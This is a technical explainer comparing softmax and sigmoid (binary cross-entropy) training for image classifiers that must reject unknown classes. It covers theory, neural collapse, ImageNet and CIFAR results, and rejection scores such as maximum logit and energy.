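Suppose that some training photographs are so blurred that they look identical, and that 70% of them show cats and 30% dogs. More generally, let q_k be P(class k | x), the share of class k among training images that look exactly like x. Averaged over those images, the part of BCE that involves class k is

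−q_k log s_k − (1 − q_k) log(1 − s_k)

Its derivative with respect to s_k is

(s_k − q_k) / (s_k (1 − s_k))

The denominator is always positive, so the loss falls as s_k rises towards q_k and grows once s_k passes q_k. Its only minimum is at s_k = q_k. For CE, the average gradient with respect to z_k is p_k − q_k, which is zero when p_k = q_k. Both losses therefore have the same ideal outputs, which for the blurred photographs are 0.7 for cat and 0.3 for dog.

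Richard and Lippmann proved this for separate outputs. They also trained small networks on artificial data with known probabilities, and the outputs added up to about 1 although nothing in the training forced them to. The estimates got worse when the network was too small or had too little data. In *Rethinking Approximate Gaussian Inference in Classification*, Mucsányi, Da Costa and Hennig (2025) use the same property to justify training with BCE. They use the modern term and call BCE a strictly proper scoring rule, which means that only the true probabilities give the best expected score.

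Since the q_k add up to 1, the K ideal sigmoid outputs also add up to 1 for every image that the training distribution can produce. An imperfect network's outputs still add up to 1 on average over the training set, if training has settled and there is no weight decay on the offsets. The average gradient for each offset is then zero, so the average output of each sigmoid equals the share of training images in its class, and these shares add up to 1.

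Like an ideal softmax, ideal sigmoids don't measure how likely an image is to show any known class, because both are trained only on images of known classes. For the earlier image with a 2% chance of showing any known class, the ideal sigmoid for cat gives 0.99, as the softmax does.

Neither loss determines the network's output in regions of input space that contain no training images. The output there depends on how the network extrapolates, so any advantage sigmoids have in rejecting unknown images must come from extrapolation. A sigmoid network can give an unknown image low outputs for every class, but no term in BCE trains it to do so.

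Softmax and sigmoid networks may well extrapolate differently, because they need different logits to produce the same probabilities. For the blurred photographs, the softmax network's cat logit must be 0.85 above its dog logit, whatever their absolute values. The sigmoid network's logits must be 0.85 for cat and −0.85 for dog, a difference of 1.69. To produce these logits, the networks must have different features or last-layer weights, and those differences also affect their outputs for images unlike any in the training set.

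### The "no" examples are other known classes

The ideal logit can be written in a form that shows what each sigmoid compares. Let π_k be the share of training images in class k, and let f_k(x) be the density of class k at x, which measures how common images like x are within that class. By Bayes' rule,

q_k = π_k f_k(x) / (π_1 f_1(x) + … + π_K f_K(x))

A sigmoid output equals q_k when its logit is log(q_k / (1 − q_k)), so the ideal logit is

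z_k = log(π_k f_k(x) / (sum of π_j f_j(x) over every class j other than k))

The numerator is the weighted density of class k and the denominator is that of all other known classes, so the formula does not include unknown classes.

For example, suppose the three classes are equally common, and a typical cat photograph has a density of 1 under cat and 0.001 under each of dog and truck. The ratio is 500, so the ideal logit is 6.2 and the ideal sigmoid output is 0.998. If all three densities are a billion times smaller for a strange image, the ratio is still 500 and the ideal output for cat is still 0.998, even though hardly any cat photograph looks like that image.

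In *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022) analyse yes-or-no classifiers that separate known images from a chosen set of other images. They show that the ideal classifier ranks images by the ratio of their density among known images to their density among the other images, so the ranking depends on which images serve as "no" examples. If these are random noise, ranking by the ratio amounts to ranking by the density of the known images. But they argue that learning to tell photographs from noise gives little useful information about photographs of other classes.

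The same reasoning applies to the cat sigmoid, whose "no" examples are dogs and trucks. It learns to use whatever features separate cats from those two classes, so it gives a fox a low output only if the fox lacks those features. The network rejects the fox only if the dog and truck sigmoids also give it low outputs. This can happen, but it depends on which features the network learned.

With only two known classes, the ideal logits are exact opposites, because each class supplies the other's only negative examples. One of the two sigmoid outputs is always at least 0.5, so a threshold of 0.5 rejects nothing. With 1,000 classes, each sigmoid learns from 999 kinds of negative example, and an unknown image is more likely to resemble some of them. Training on unknown images as well would change the formula by adding another density to the denominator.

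### Far from the training data

The losses do not determine a network's outputs away from the training images, so these have to be worked out from the network's structure. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) did this for the softmax in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*. Their proof covers networks that combine ReLU units, which output max(0, t) for an input t, with other standard parts such as convolutions and pooling.

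Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. Take an image x and multiply all its pixel values by a growing number α. The scaled images lie on a straight ray. Because each region is convex, the ray cannot return to a region after leaving it, and because there are finitely many regions, it must eventually stay in one for good. From there on,

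z_k(αx) = α·m_k + a_k

where m_k is the slope of the logit for class k along the ray and a_k is a constant. Let c be the class with the largest slope. Its softmax output is

p_c = 1 / (1 + (sum of exp(α(m_k − m_c) + a_k − a_c) over every class k other than c))

Every m_k − m_c is negative, so each exponential shrinks to zero as α grows and p_c tends to 1. The argument fails only if two classes tie for the largest slope. Hein and colleagues prove that this almost never happens, under the mild assumption that no two logits have the same linear part within a region. Dividing all logits by a constant, a common way to reduce overconfidence, doesn't change the limit.

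Hein and colleagues also tested the theorem on trained networks by scaling up random noise until the softmax confidence reached 99.9%. The median scaling factor needed was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST digits, 8.1 for CIFAR-10 and 28.1 for SVHN. Pixel values have an upper limit, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to images, and most of the scaled inputs were no longer valid images. But after they clipped the pixels to the valid range, at least 98.7% of the inputs on every dataset still had a confidence above 95%. These inputs are saturated noise, so the result is only weak evidence about photographs of unknown objects.

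The sigmoid case follows from the same linear form. The output for class k is

s_k = 1 / (1 + exp(−α·m_k − a_k))

As α grows, the sigmoid output for class k tends to 1 if m_k is positive, tends to 0 if m_k is negative, and stays constant if m_k is zero. The largest sigmoid output therefore tends to 1 if any class has a positive slope, and to 0 only if all slopes are negative. With slopes of −1, −2 and −4, the softmax output for the first class tends to 1 while every sigmoid output tends to 0. With slopes of 1, −2 and −4, the softmax and sigmoid outputs for the first class both tend to 1.

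So sigmoids can avoid the problem in some directions, whereas the softmax has it in almost all of them. The theorem doesn't establish how many directions have only negative slopes, which depends on the trained weights. Far along the ray, the feature vector h grows in proportion to a fixed vector g, so the slope for class k is w_k·g. If the last layer's class vectors w_k add up to zero, the slopes do too, so they cannot all be negative.

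Networks trained with a softmax and weight decay have class vectors that sum to nearly zero, so replacing the softmax with sigmoids after training would leave the confidence high in nearly every direction in feature space. Training with binary cross-entropy (BCE) allows a nonzero sum, so the logits can all decrease along the same direction.

A negative starting offset doesn't help far along a ray, because it only changes the constant a_k, and any positive slope eventually outweighs it. It matters more for unknown images with unusually short feature vectors, which Pearce and colleagues found to be common. As h shrinks towards zero, each logit approaches its offset, so if the offsets are still near −log(K − 1), every sigmoid output approaches 1/K and the image is easy to reject. But a softmax with equal offsets also approaches 1/K for every class, so short features alone give sigmoids no clear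 advantage.

Changing how the last layer computes the logits can also control the extrapolation. Padhy and colleagues computed each class's logit as the negative distance between the feature vector and a learned centre for that class, so that all logits fall as the features move away from every centre. In a two-dimensional example with ten classes, sigmoid-style outputs gave high confidence only around the training data. A softmax on the same kind of logits gave high confidence over regions that extended indefinitely, because it still depended only on the differences between the distances.

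## What training with sigmoid outputs does to features and to accuracy on known classes

CE and BCE have the same ideal outputs but need different logits to produce them, so the two losses may lead a network to learn different features. *BCE vs. CE in Deep Feature Learning* (Li, Xiao and Shen, 2025) analysed this difference and measured it in trained networks. A follow-up, *Comparing Classification and Feature Learning by Analyzing Their Loss Functions* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), fixed the lengths of the feature and class vectors and added tests on unknown classes.

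### One boundary for all images

Cross-entropy (CE) compares the logits of an image only with each other, whereas binary cross-entropy (BCE) compares each logit with zero. The logit for class k, w_k·h + b_k, is positive when w_k·h exceeds −b_k. This threshold is the same for every image, so under BCE the offset b_k sets a single boundary on w_k·h for the whole dataset.

If the two earlier sets of logits (8, 2, 1 and −2, −8, −9) both come from cat images, both images have a low CE, even though the first image's dog logit (2) is higher than the second image's cat logit (−2). CE training does little to change this, because its gradient for the cat logit is −0.003 for both images. The BCE gradient is −0.0003 for the first image and −0.88 for the second, so BCE training raises the low cat logit and hardly moves the high one.

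Li, Xiao and Shen measure this property with *uniform accuracy*. An image counts as correct only if a boundary shared by all images lies between the logit of its true class and its other logits. For the two cats, ordinary accuracy is 100% but uniform accuracy is 50%, because any boundary that works for one image fails for the other.

Three networks already trained on ImageNet for 90 epochs (passes through the training images) were trained for another 30 with each loss.

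| Network | Accuracy, CE | Accuracy, BCE | Uniform accuracy, CE | Uniform accuracy, BCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.74% | 77.12% | 34.48% | 66.92% |
| ResNet-101 | 78.47% | 78.88% | 38.85% | 70.46% |
| DenseNet-161 | 78.58% | 79.19% | 43.56% | 69.08% |

BCE training nearly doubles uniform accuracy in two of the three networks and raises ordinary accuracy by about half a percentage point. The gain in uniform accuracy is expected because BCE directly penalises logits on the wrong side of a shared boundary. Low uniform accuracy doesn't harm ordinary classification, which compares logits only within an image. It could matter for rejection, which compares scores between images, but uniform accuracy is measured only on known images.

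### Neural collapse

If training continues long after a network labels every training image correctly, its features often settle into a regular pattern called *neural collapse*. Papyan, Han and Donoho first described it in 2020. It has three parts:

- All training images of a class get nearly the same feature vector.
- The centres of the classes spread out evenly, as far apart in angle as possible. The cosine of the angle between any two is −1/(K − 1), so three classes form an equilateral triangle and four form a regular tetrahedron.
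- Each class vector w_k points in the same direction as the centre of its class.

Earlier work proved that CE is lowest when the features have this geometry, and Li, Xiao and Shen proved the same for BCE. The proofs assume that every class has the same number of training images and that the feature vector has at least K − 1 dimensions. They also treat each image's features as free variables and leave out the network that must compute them from pixels. The theorems therefore describe the best possible arrangement of the training images but do not show where unknown images end up.

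The two losses differ in the offsets. At the minimum of CE, all offsets are equal, but without weight decay on them their common value can be anything, since the softmax cancels it. BCE has exactly one best value. The 2026 paper derives it for feature and class vectors of length 1, with logits

z_k = γ w_k·h + b_k

where γ is a fixed *scale factor*. (The paper subtracts its biases, so they have the opposite sign to the offsets here.) At the ideal geometry, the true class has the logit γ + b and every other class has −γ/(K − 1) + b. As the previous section showed, the gradient for the offsets is zero when the average outputs add up to 1, which gives

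1 / (1 + exp(−γ − b)) + (K − 1) / (1 + exp(γ/(K − 1) − b)) = 1

With ten classes and a scale of 8, the solution is b = −4.67. The sigmoid output is then 0.965 for the true class and 0.004 for each of the others. As the scale shrinks towards zero, b approaches −log(K − 1), the usual starting offset.

Li, Xiao and Shen confirmed the difference experimentally by training ResNet-18 networks on MNIST digits from nine starting offsets, with no weight decay on the offsets. The offsets stayed almost exactly at their starting values under CE, but under BCE the learned offsets separated the true-class scores from the others whatever the starting value.

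The theorem also implies that, in the ideal geometry, sigmoid outputs contain no information about an image that softmax outputs lack. The class vectors sum to zero, so the average of an image's K logits equals the offset b for every image, known or unknown. The softmax discards only this average, so anyone who knows b can recover the sigmoid outputs from the softmax outputs. A fully collapsed BCE network could still reject unknown images better than a CE network, but only because its earlier layers give those images different features.

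### How quickly each loss reaches the ideal geometry

Li, Xiao and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on MNIST at various scales and counted the epochs until every training image was close to the ideal geometry. They counted an image as close when the cosine between its features and each class vector was within 0.001 of its ideal value, or within 0.0035 for scales of 5 and above.

| Scale factor | Epochs, CE | Epochs, BCE |
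|---|---|---|
| 2 | 28 | 24 |
| 4 | 64 | 22 |
| 6 | 77 | 15 |
| 8 | 435 | 37 |
| 9 | 1,448 | 53 |
| 10 | more than 4,000 | 83 |
| 16 | not run | 2,076 |

Training slows exponentially with both losses as the scale grows, but much sooner with CE. This follows from the formulas for the ideal geometry. With ten classes and a scale of 9, the CE gradient for the true class is only −0.0004 once an image reaches its ideal position, while the BCE gradient is −0.02. For large scales, the size of the CE gradient is roughly the square of the BCE gradient, so the gradient that moves the last images into place decays at twice the exponential rate. The BCE gradient reaches −0.0004 at a scale of 16, where training took 2,076 epochs, the same order of magnitude as the 1,448 that CE took at a scale of 9.

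These counts measure how long the features take to become almost perfectly regular, not how long the network takes to become accurate. In a separate 200-epoch experiment on CIFAR-10, both losses reached 100% training accuracy at every scale from 5 to 64, although the features were far from collapsed at the larger scales.

Sigmoid and softmax networks trained for an ordinary length of time still have somewhat different features. Li, Xiao and Shen trained 24 pairs of networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, varying the architecture, the optimiser and the *data augmentation* (random changes to the training images). On test images, features within a class were more similar under BCE in 23 of the 24 pairs. Features of different classes were further apart under BCE in only 16 pairs, including just half of the CIFAR-100 pairs.

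Most image classifiers cannot reach the ideal geometry exactly. A standard ResNet ends its feature layers with a ReLU, so no feature is negative and no two feature vectors can be more than 90 degrees apart. The main CIFAR-10 measurements in the follow-up come from networks without this last ReLU.

### Where trained networks put the boundary

Both papers attribute BCE's better features to the offsets. The CIFAR-10 measurements support this at small scales but not at large ones. The table shows ResNet-18 networks trained with plain gradient descent from an offset of zero. The ideal offsets come from the equation above, and the last two columns are calculated from the 2026 paper's average logits on training images.

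| Scale factor | Ideal offset, BCE | Learned offset, BCE | Average logit before the offset, BCE | Average logit before the offset, CE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −4.67 | −4.65 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 16 | −8.21 | −1.35 | −4.3 | 0.1 |
| 32 | −15.32 | −0.20 | −9.6 | 0.8 |
| 64 | −29.54 | −0.02 | −16.7 | 0.6 |

At a scale of 8, the offset lowers the logits, as the theorem predicts. At 32 and 64, the offset barely moves from zero, and the network lowers its logits by changing the class vectors instead. They no longer sum to zero, and their average points away from the features of the training images. This is probably because the scale factor multiplies the effect of the class vectors but not that of the offsets, so changing the vectors lowers the loss faster.

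When the average class vector is nonzero, the common level of the logits can differ between images, so sigmoid outputs can contain information that the softmax discards. But the common level is negative for images that share the training images' typical direction in feature space. An unknown image with no component in that direction would have a common level near zero, which is higher than that of the known images, while the argument for sigmoids requires it to be lower.

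### Accuracy on small datasets

The same networks show how much the accuracy comparison depends on the scale. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 test images after training without data augmentation or weight decay.

| Scale factor | CE | BCE |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 44.18% | 44.12% |
| 1 | 61.54% | 58.41% |
| 2 | 78.95% | 76.76% |
| 4 | 80.69% | 82.34% |
| 5 | 80.16% | 82.70% |
| 16 | 78.91% | 82.14% |
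| 32 | 77.84% | 81.69% |
| 64 | 77.46% | 82.54% |

CE is more accurate than BCE at every scale tested up to 2, and BCE is more accurate at every scale tested from 3 upwards. Neither loss works well at small scales. At a scale of 1, the softmax output for the true class is only 0.25 even with the ideal geometry, and slight differences between the offsets can change the predicted label.

CE reaches 80.69% at its best scale and BCE 82.70%, a difference of 2.0 points. At a scale of 64, which is common in face recognition, BCE leads by 5.1 points, but this overstates its advantage because anyone using CE could choose a better scale.

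Standard training methods shrink the difference further. Li, Xiao and colleagues also trained networks at a scale of 32 with several kinds of augmentation and weight decay, and searched for a good learning rate for each combination. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with plain gradient descent, CE reached 95.90% and BCE 95.97%. CE was ahead in five of 18 such comparisons, which covered three architectures, two optimisers and three datasets.

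The largest gain for BCE was 2.5 points, for a vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches) on CIFAR-10. BCE gained 1.0 to 2.0 points with the two ResNets on Tiny ImageNet, a set of smaller pictures from 200 ImageNet classes. The largest gain for CE was 0.9 points, for a vision transformer on Tiny ImageNet.

The 2025 paper, which did not fix the lengths of the vectors, reports similar results for its 24 pairs. BCE was more accurate in 19 pairs, CE was more accurate in four, and one pair tied after rounding. Most differences were below one percentage point. Half a point is 50 images in a test set of 10,000, so a single difference of this size is weak evidence, but the direction was fairly consistent across the pairs.

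BCE may help more when some classes have far fewer training images than others. Both papers tested versions of CIFAR-100 with class sizes made artificially unequal. When the largest class had ten times as many images as the smallest, BCE gained 0.6 points in the first paper and 0.2 in the second. When it had 100 times as many, BCE gained 1.4 and 2.7 points. The neural-collapse theorems do not cover this case because they assume classes of equal size.

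### A test with unknown classes

The 2026 paper also tested whether BCE training improves rejection. For MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10, the networks were trained on six randomly chosen classes, and images from the other four were treated as unknown. In a fourth test, CIFAR+50, the networks were trained on four CIFAR-10 classes, and the unknown images came from 50 CIFAR-100 classes. The scale factor was 32. Results are averages over five random trials.

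| Test | AUROC, CE | AUROC, BCE | OSCR, CE | OSCR, BCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.986 | 0.992 | 0.985 | 0.990 |
| SVHN | 0.943 | 0.951 | 0.924 | 0.934 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.842 | 0.858 | 0.819 | 0.837 |
| CIFAR+50 | 0.878 | 0.902 | 0.857 | 0.885 |

BCE scores better on both measures in all four tests, so it separates known from unknown images better without making the labels less accurate. The gains in AUROC are modest, between 0.006 and 0.024. All four tests use small images and at most six known classes, so they don't show whether the gain would hold with hundreds of classes.

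The starting offset made little difference. With offsets of 0, −5 and −10, BCE's lead in AUROC on CIFAR-10 stayed between 0.015 and 0.018.

Li, Xiao and colleagues attribute the gains to the offsets, because BCE did much worse without them. Its AUROC on SVHN fell from about 0.95 to 0.67, below the 0.94 of CE without offsets. Two problems weaken this evidence. Removing the offsets also lowered the AUROC of CE on CIFAR-10 from 0.84 to 0.74, although in theory they should hardly affect CE. And for BCE without offsets on SVHN, the paper reports an OSCR of 0.710 and an AUROC of 0.666. OSCR cannot exceed AUROC, so at least one of these numbers is wrong.

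### Accuracy on ImageNet

In the most careful comparison, networks with sigmoid outputs were more accurate on ImageNet than networks with softmax outputs, even though the imbalance between positive and negative examples could have lowered their accuracy. For *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?* (2020), Kornblith, Chen and colleagues trained eight ResNet-50 networks from scratch with each of nine training objectives. They started the sigmoid offsets at −log K and used images held out from the training set to choose the stopping point separately for each loss. The softmax networks averaged 77.0% accuracy and the sigmoid networks 77.9%, with standard errors of about 0.05 points.

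The gain also appeared with another architecture and with stronger training methods, including AutoAugment, which applies an automatically chosen set of image distortions, and Mixup, which blends pairs of training images and their labels.

| Network and training | Softmax | Sigmoids |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard augmentation | 77.0% | 77.9% |
| ResNet-50, AutoAugment | 77.7% | 78.5% |
| ResNet-50, AutoAugment, about twice as many epochs | 77.9% | 78.9% |
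| ResNet-50, Mixup | 78.0% | 78.5% |
| Inception v3, standard augmentation | 78.6% | 79.1% |

But plain softmax training is a weak baseline. Label smoothing, which trains a softmax towards targets slightly below 1 for the true class, reached 77.6% with standard augmentation. A softmax on logits computed from cosines reached 77.9%, the same as sigmoids. Combining sigmoids with other such changes brought no meaningful further gain, which led Kornblith and colleagues to suggest that they all work in similar ways. The sigmoid networks were slightly less accurate than the softmax networks on the training images (93.2% against 93.6%), as expected if BCE reduces overfitting.

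Sigmoids also kept most of their advantage on images of known classes that looked different from the training images. Switching from softmax to sigmoids raised accuracy from 65.0% to 65.9% on a newly collected ImageNet test set and from 21.8% to 22.6% on sketches. On paintings, cartoons and other renditions, accuracy was almost the same, at 36.8% for softmax and 36.6% for sigmoids.

*ResNet strikes back* (Wightman et al., 2021) recommended BCE for training ResNets, and DeiT III, a training recipe for vision transformers, later adopted it. According to Li, Xiao and Shen, Wightman and colleagues chose BCE because it suits Mixup and CutMix, which put objects from several training images into one. The accuracy of such a recipe therefore reflects the augmentation as well as the effect of BCE.

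Two results count against this explanation of BCE's advantage. Li, Xiao and Shen found gains from BCE on CIFAR when the only augmentation was random cropping and flipping. In the ImageNet table above, Mixup reduced the advantage of sigmoids from 0.9 to 0.5 points. Mixup should have increased that advantage if BCE helped mainly because it suits mixed images.

Mucsányi and colleagues compared the softmax loss with the sigmoid loss (BCE) within three methods that estimate how uncertain each logit is. They started from a ResNet-50 trained with a softmax and trained it for another 50 epochs on ImageNet, with five random seeds per method. The sigmoid versions were at least as accurate as the softmax versions. They also report that BCE improved the underlying networks even without the uncertainty estimates.

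### When one label is not enough

Accuracy differences of less than a percentage point on ImageNet partly depend on how its labels were chosen. Each image has one official label, even if it shows several objects. Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020), in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, collected new labels for the 50,000 validation images and allowed several per image. About 29% of the images they relabelled showed several objects or belonged to a category with more than one ImageNet name, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses".

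A network can gain accuracy by learning the biases of the original labelling process. For example, 87% of the images that show a desktop computer also show a monitor. A model that picked one of the correct labels at random would match the official label "desktop computer" about 30% of the time, but two leading models did so 71% of the time. Recent progress looked considerably smaller under the new labels, which count a prediction as correct if it names anything that the annotators found in the image.

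Sigmoids keep their advantage under these fairer labels. Beyer and colleagues proposed two changes to training for such crowded images, which raised accuracy on both the old and the new labels. According to Kornblith and colleagues, Beyer and colleagues found sigmoids more accurate than a softmax on ImageNet. *Multi-label Iterated Learning for Image Classification with Label Ambiguity* (2021) replaced only the loss and reports gains of about 2% for ResNet-18 and 4% for ResNet-50 on the new labels.

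Each training image has only one label, so the ideal outputs are the same under both losses, as they were for the blurred photographs of cats and dogs. Any benefit must therefore come from how a real network learns from such labels, rather than from the fact that sigmoid outputs can be high for both the computer and the monitor.

### Class separation and new classes

Kornblith and colleagues also examined what the better losses do to the features. They measured *class separation* as

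R² = 1 − (average distance within classes) / (average distance overall)

where the distance between two images is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between their feature vectors. A value of 1 means that all images of a class have features pointing in the same direction. The softmax networks had a class separation of 0.349 and the sigmoid networks 0.427, which agrees with the more compact features that Li, Xiao and Shen found on smaller datasets. This is a moderate increase, since the cosine-based softmax reached 0.641 with the same accuracy as sigmoids.

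Greater separation made the features less useful for other classes. Kornblith and colleagues froze the trained networks and fitted a linear classifier to their features for each of eight other datasets. Softmax features gave higher accuracy on six, including cars (60.3% against 56.1%) and bird species (55.4% against 52.3%). The two tied on scenes, and sigmoid features gave higher accuracy on cats and dogs (92.5% against 92.0%). The cats and dogs dataset is a poor test of new classes because 25 of its 37 breeds are also ImageNet classes.

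Of the nine objectives, the ones that separated classes more almost always gave lower accuracy on other datasets (rank correlation −0.93). Features that vary less within a class contain less of the detail that a new task might need. The choice of loss mainly affected the last layers of the network, and when all layers could adapt to the new dataset, the difference between softmax and sigmoids disappeared (average accuracy was 86.2% for softmax and 86.3% for sigmoids).

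Greater separation between known classes could help or harm rejection. Compact classes leave more room between them, and an unknown image that falls there is easy to reject. But if the features discard variation within the known classes, they may also discard what distinguishes an unknown class from them, and images of that class would then fall inside a known cluster. The transfer tests cannot show which effect is stronger, because they measure how well the features separate new classes from one another, not from the known ones.

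## The score that decides whether an image is rejected

Comparisons of softmax and sigmoid classifiers often fail to separate the training loss from the confidence score. The loss affects the logits that the network learns to give each image. The score turns those K logits into the single number that the system compares with its threshold, and almost any score can be used with either loss. A study that compares the maximum softmax probability (MSP) of a CE-trained network with the largest sigmoid output of a BCE-trained one changes both the loss and the score, so its results can't show which of them made the difference.

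### The largest sigmoid output and the largest logit

The sigmoid function always rises with its input, so

max s_k = 1 / (1 + exp(−max z_k))

If one image has a higher maximum logit than another, it also has a higher maximum sigmoid output. AUROC, FPR95 and OSCR depend only on the labels and the order of the scores, so they are the same for both scores. A threshold of t on the sigmoid output corresponds to a threshold of log(t / (1 − t)) on the logit, which is 0 for t = 0.5 and 2.20 for t = 0.9. The only practical difference is that 32-bit arithmetic rounds the sigmoid output to exactly 1 for any logit above about 17, which creates ties, so the logit is the safer choice.

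The maximum logit is also available from a softmax-trained network, without retraining. Adding the same constant to all of an image's logits doesn't change the cross-entropy loss, so a fixed threshold such as 0.5 on the sigmoid output has no meaning for this network. But adding one constant to the logits of all images doesn't change how the images rank by maximum logit, and the system can set its threshold from held-out images of known classes.

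### A grid of losses and scores

Crossing the two losses with two of the scores gives four systems.

| Training loss | Score: MSP | Score: maximum logit |
|---|---|---|
| CE | the usual softmax system | the same network with another score |
| BCE | a softmax applied to sigmoid-trained logits | the usual sigmoid system |

Other scores add more columns. Each row is one network, so switching scores within a row doesn't change the labels or the ID accuracy, while switching to another row can affect both the labels and the scores.

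The usual comparison runs diagonally, from the top left to the bottom right. If M(loss, score) is a measure such as AUROC, the difference splits into two parts:

M(BCE, max logit) − M(CE, MSP) = [M(CE, max logit) − M(CE, MSP)] + [M(BCE, max logit) − M(CE, max logit)]

The first bracket is the effect of the score and the second is the effect of the loss. Going through the bottom-left cell instead can give a different split if the new score helps one network more than the other. A fair comparison therefore needs all four cells.

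van den Bergh, Bisgin and colleagues (2026), in *Circumventing Magnitude Collapse via Modular Two-Stage Open-Set Recognition*, crossed five training methods with five scores in this way. When training used only known classes, the two effects were almost independent. For example, a score called GHOST, which checks how far an image's features lie from those typical of the predicted class, added about 1.5 points with either of two training methods. But all five methods train through a softmax, so the experiment doesn't show whether the effects are also independent under BCE.

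### The maximum logit

*Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2019) proposed the maximum logit because MSP works poorly when many classes are similar. Given a clear photograph of a dog, a network may split the probability among several breeds, so the image gets a low MSP even though it is familiar. The paper compared the two scores on ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet or on Places365, a collection of images of 365 kinds of scene.

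| Known classes | Unknown images | AUROC, MSP | AUROC, maximum logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Textures | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| ImageNet | LSUN scenes | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| ImageNet | Places365 scenes | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| ImageNet | artificial blobs | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Places365 | Textures | 0.65 | 0.79 |
| Places365 | other kinds of scene | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| Places365 | artificial blobs | 0.72 | 0.98 |

The gain is large for some unknown images but small for others, including the scenes most similar to the known ones. On CIFAR-10, whose ten classes have little in common, the average AUROC rose only from 0.901 to 0.902.

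Another common explanation, only partly correct, is that the softmax removes information about the length of the feature vector, which tends to be shorter for unknown images. *Open-Set Recognition* (2021) recommends the maximum logit for this reason, and *A Baseline Study and Benchmark for Few-Shot Open-Set Action Recognition* (2026) repeats the argument for video. The softmax does keep some of this information, because a longer feature vector also increases the differences between the logits, which the softmax preserves.

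The earlier example of the pets and the teapot suggests a better explanation. The picture of a cat and a dog had logits 5, 5 and −4, the teapot had 0.7, 0 and 0, and MSP was 0.50 for both. Subtracting each image's average logit gives 3, 3 and −6 for the pets and 0.47, −0.23 and −0.23 for the teapot. Both averages are now zero, so the softmax loses no information. MSP is still 0.50 for both images, while the maximum logits are 3 for the pets and 0.47 for the teapot.

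The maximum softmax probability (MSP) depends mostly on how far the top logit is above the next-highest logits. In a network whose logits sum to zero, the maximum logit equals the difference between the top logit and the average of all logits. The two scores can therefore rank images differently even if the average logit is the same for every image, and in softmax-trained networks that average often varies little.

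### The energy score

Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a score that uses every logit:

energy score = log(exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K))

(They call the negative of this quantity the energy, so a known image should have low energy and a high score.) The sum is the denominator of the softmax. Taking the logarithm of the largest softmax output therefore gives

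log MSP = maximum logit − energy score

The common level is part of both terms on the right, and the subtraction removes it.

| Image | Logits | MSP | Maximum logit | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | 8, 2, 1 | 0.997 | 8 | 8.003 |
| Image 2 | −2, −8, −9 | 0.997 | −2 | −1.997 |
| Cat and dog | 5, 5, −4 | 0.50 | 5 | 5.69 |
| Teapot | 0.7, 0, 0 | 0.50 | 0.7 | 1.39 |

MSP always lies between 1/K and 1, so the energy score exceeds the maximum logit by at most log K. If two images have the same maximum logit, the more ambiguous one gets the higher energy score, because its large logits for other classes add to the sum.

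Liu and colleagues compared MSP with the energy score on WideResNet classifiers, using six sets of unknown images. They used the same networks for both scores, so the error rates on known classes were the same (5.16% for CIFAR-10 and 24.04% for CIFAR-100).

| Known classes | Unknown images | FPR95, MSP | FPR95, energy | AUROC, MSP | AUROC, energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | average of six sets | 51.0% | 33.0% | 0.909 | 0.919 |
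| CIFAR-10 | Textures | 59.3% | 52.8% | 0.885 | 0.852 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 48.5% | 35.6% | 0.919 | 0.910 |
| CIFAR-100 | average of six sets | 80.4% | 73.6% | 0.755 | 0.796 |

Compared with MSP, the energy score improved FPR95 on Textures and SVHN but worsened AUROC. FPR95 measures performance at only one threshold, so the energy score must have done worse than MSP at other thresholds. The large drop in average FPR95 on CIFAR-10 overstates the improvement for a system that uses a stricter threshold.

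Liu and colleagues illustrate the energy score's advantage with a CIFAR-10 photograph and an image of a house number. The MSP is 1.0 for the photograph and 0.99 for the house number, while the energy scores are 11.19 and 7.11. The wider gap between the energy scores doesn't matter by itself, since MSP already ranks the two images correctly.

They also argue that the energy score follows the density of the training images, so that rare kinds of image score low. CE training doesn't guarantee this, because adding the same amount to all of an image's logits changes its energy score but not its loss. The support for the energy score therefore comes from test results.

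A score can also improve AUROC while becoming worse at separating the classifier's mistakes from its correct predictions. Xia and Bouganis, in *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data*, studied systems that should reject both unknown images and known images that the classifier would mislabel. With a ResNet-50 trained on 200 ImageNet classes, the energy score separated known from unknown images better than MSP did, but only because it gave mislabelled known images scores closer to those of correctly labelled ones. It separated unknown images from correctly labelled ones no better than MSP. Such a gain raises AUROC but not OSCR, which gives no credit for accepting a mislabelled image.

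### Adding up the evidence for several labels

Sigmoid outputs are standard in multi-label tasks. Hendrycks and colleagues also tested the maximum logit on these tasks, with 20 unknown classes such as dolphins and croissants. It reached an AUROC of 0.909 on PASCAL VOC, which has 20 object classes, and 0.903 on MS-COCO, which has 80. Averaging the logits did no better than guessing on VOC (0.479) and little better on COCO (0.555), because the logits of the many absent objects dominate the average.

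Wang, Bocchieri and colleagues (2021), in *Can multi-label classification networks know what they don't know?*, proposed a sum instead:

multi-label energy = log(1 + exp(z_1)) + … + log(1 + exp(z_K))

Each term is close to z_k when the logit is large and close to zero when it is very negative, so objects in the image raise the score and absent ones barely affect it. In one of their examples, a photograph of a dog, a car, a chair and a person had a sum of 3.23, although its largest term was 1.63. An unknown image misclassified as a bird had a larger top term, 2.14, but a sum of only 2.19.

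| Known classes | AUROC, MSP | AUROC, maximum logit | AUROC, multi-label energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MS-COCO | 0.737 | 0.891 | 0.927 |
| PASCAL VOC | 0.793 | 0.892 | 0.911 |
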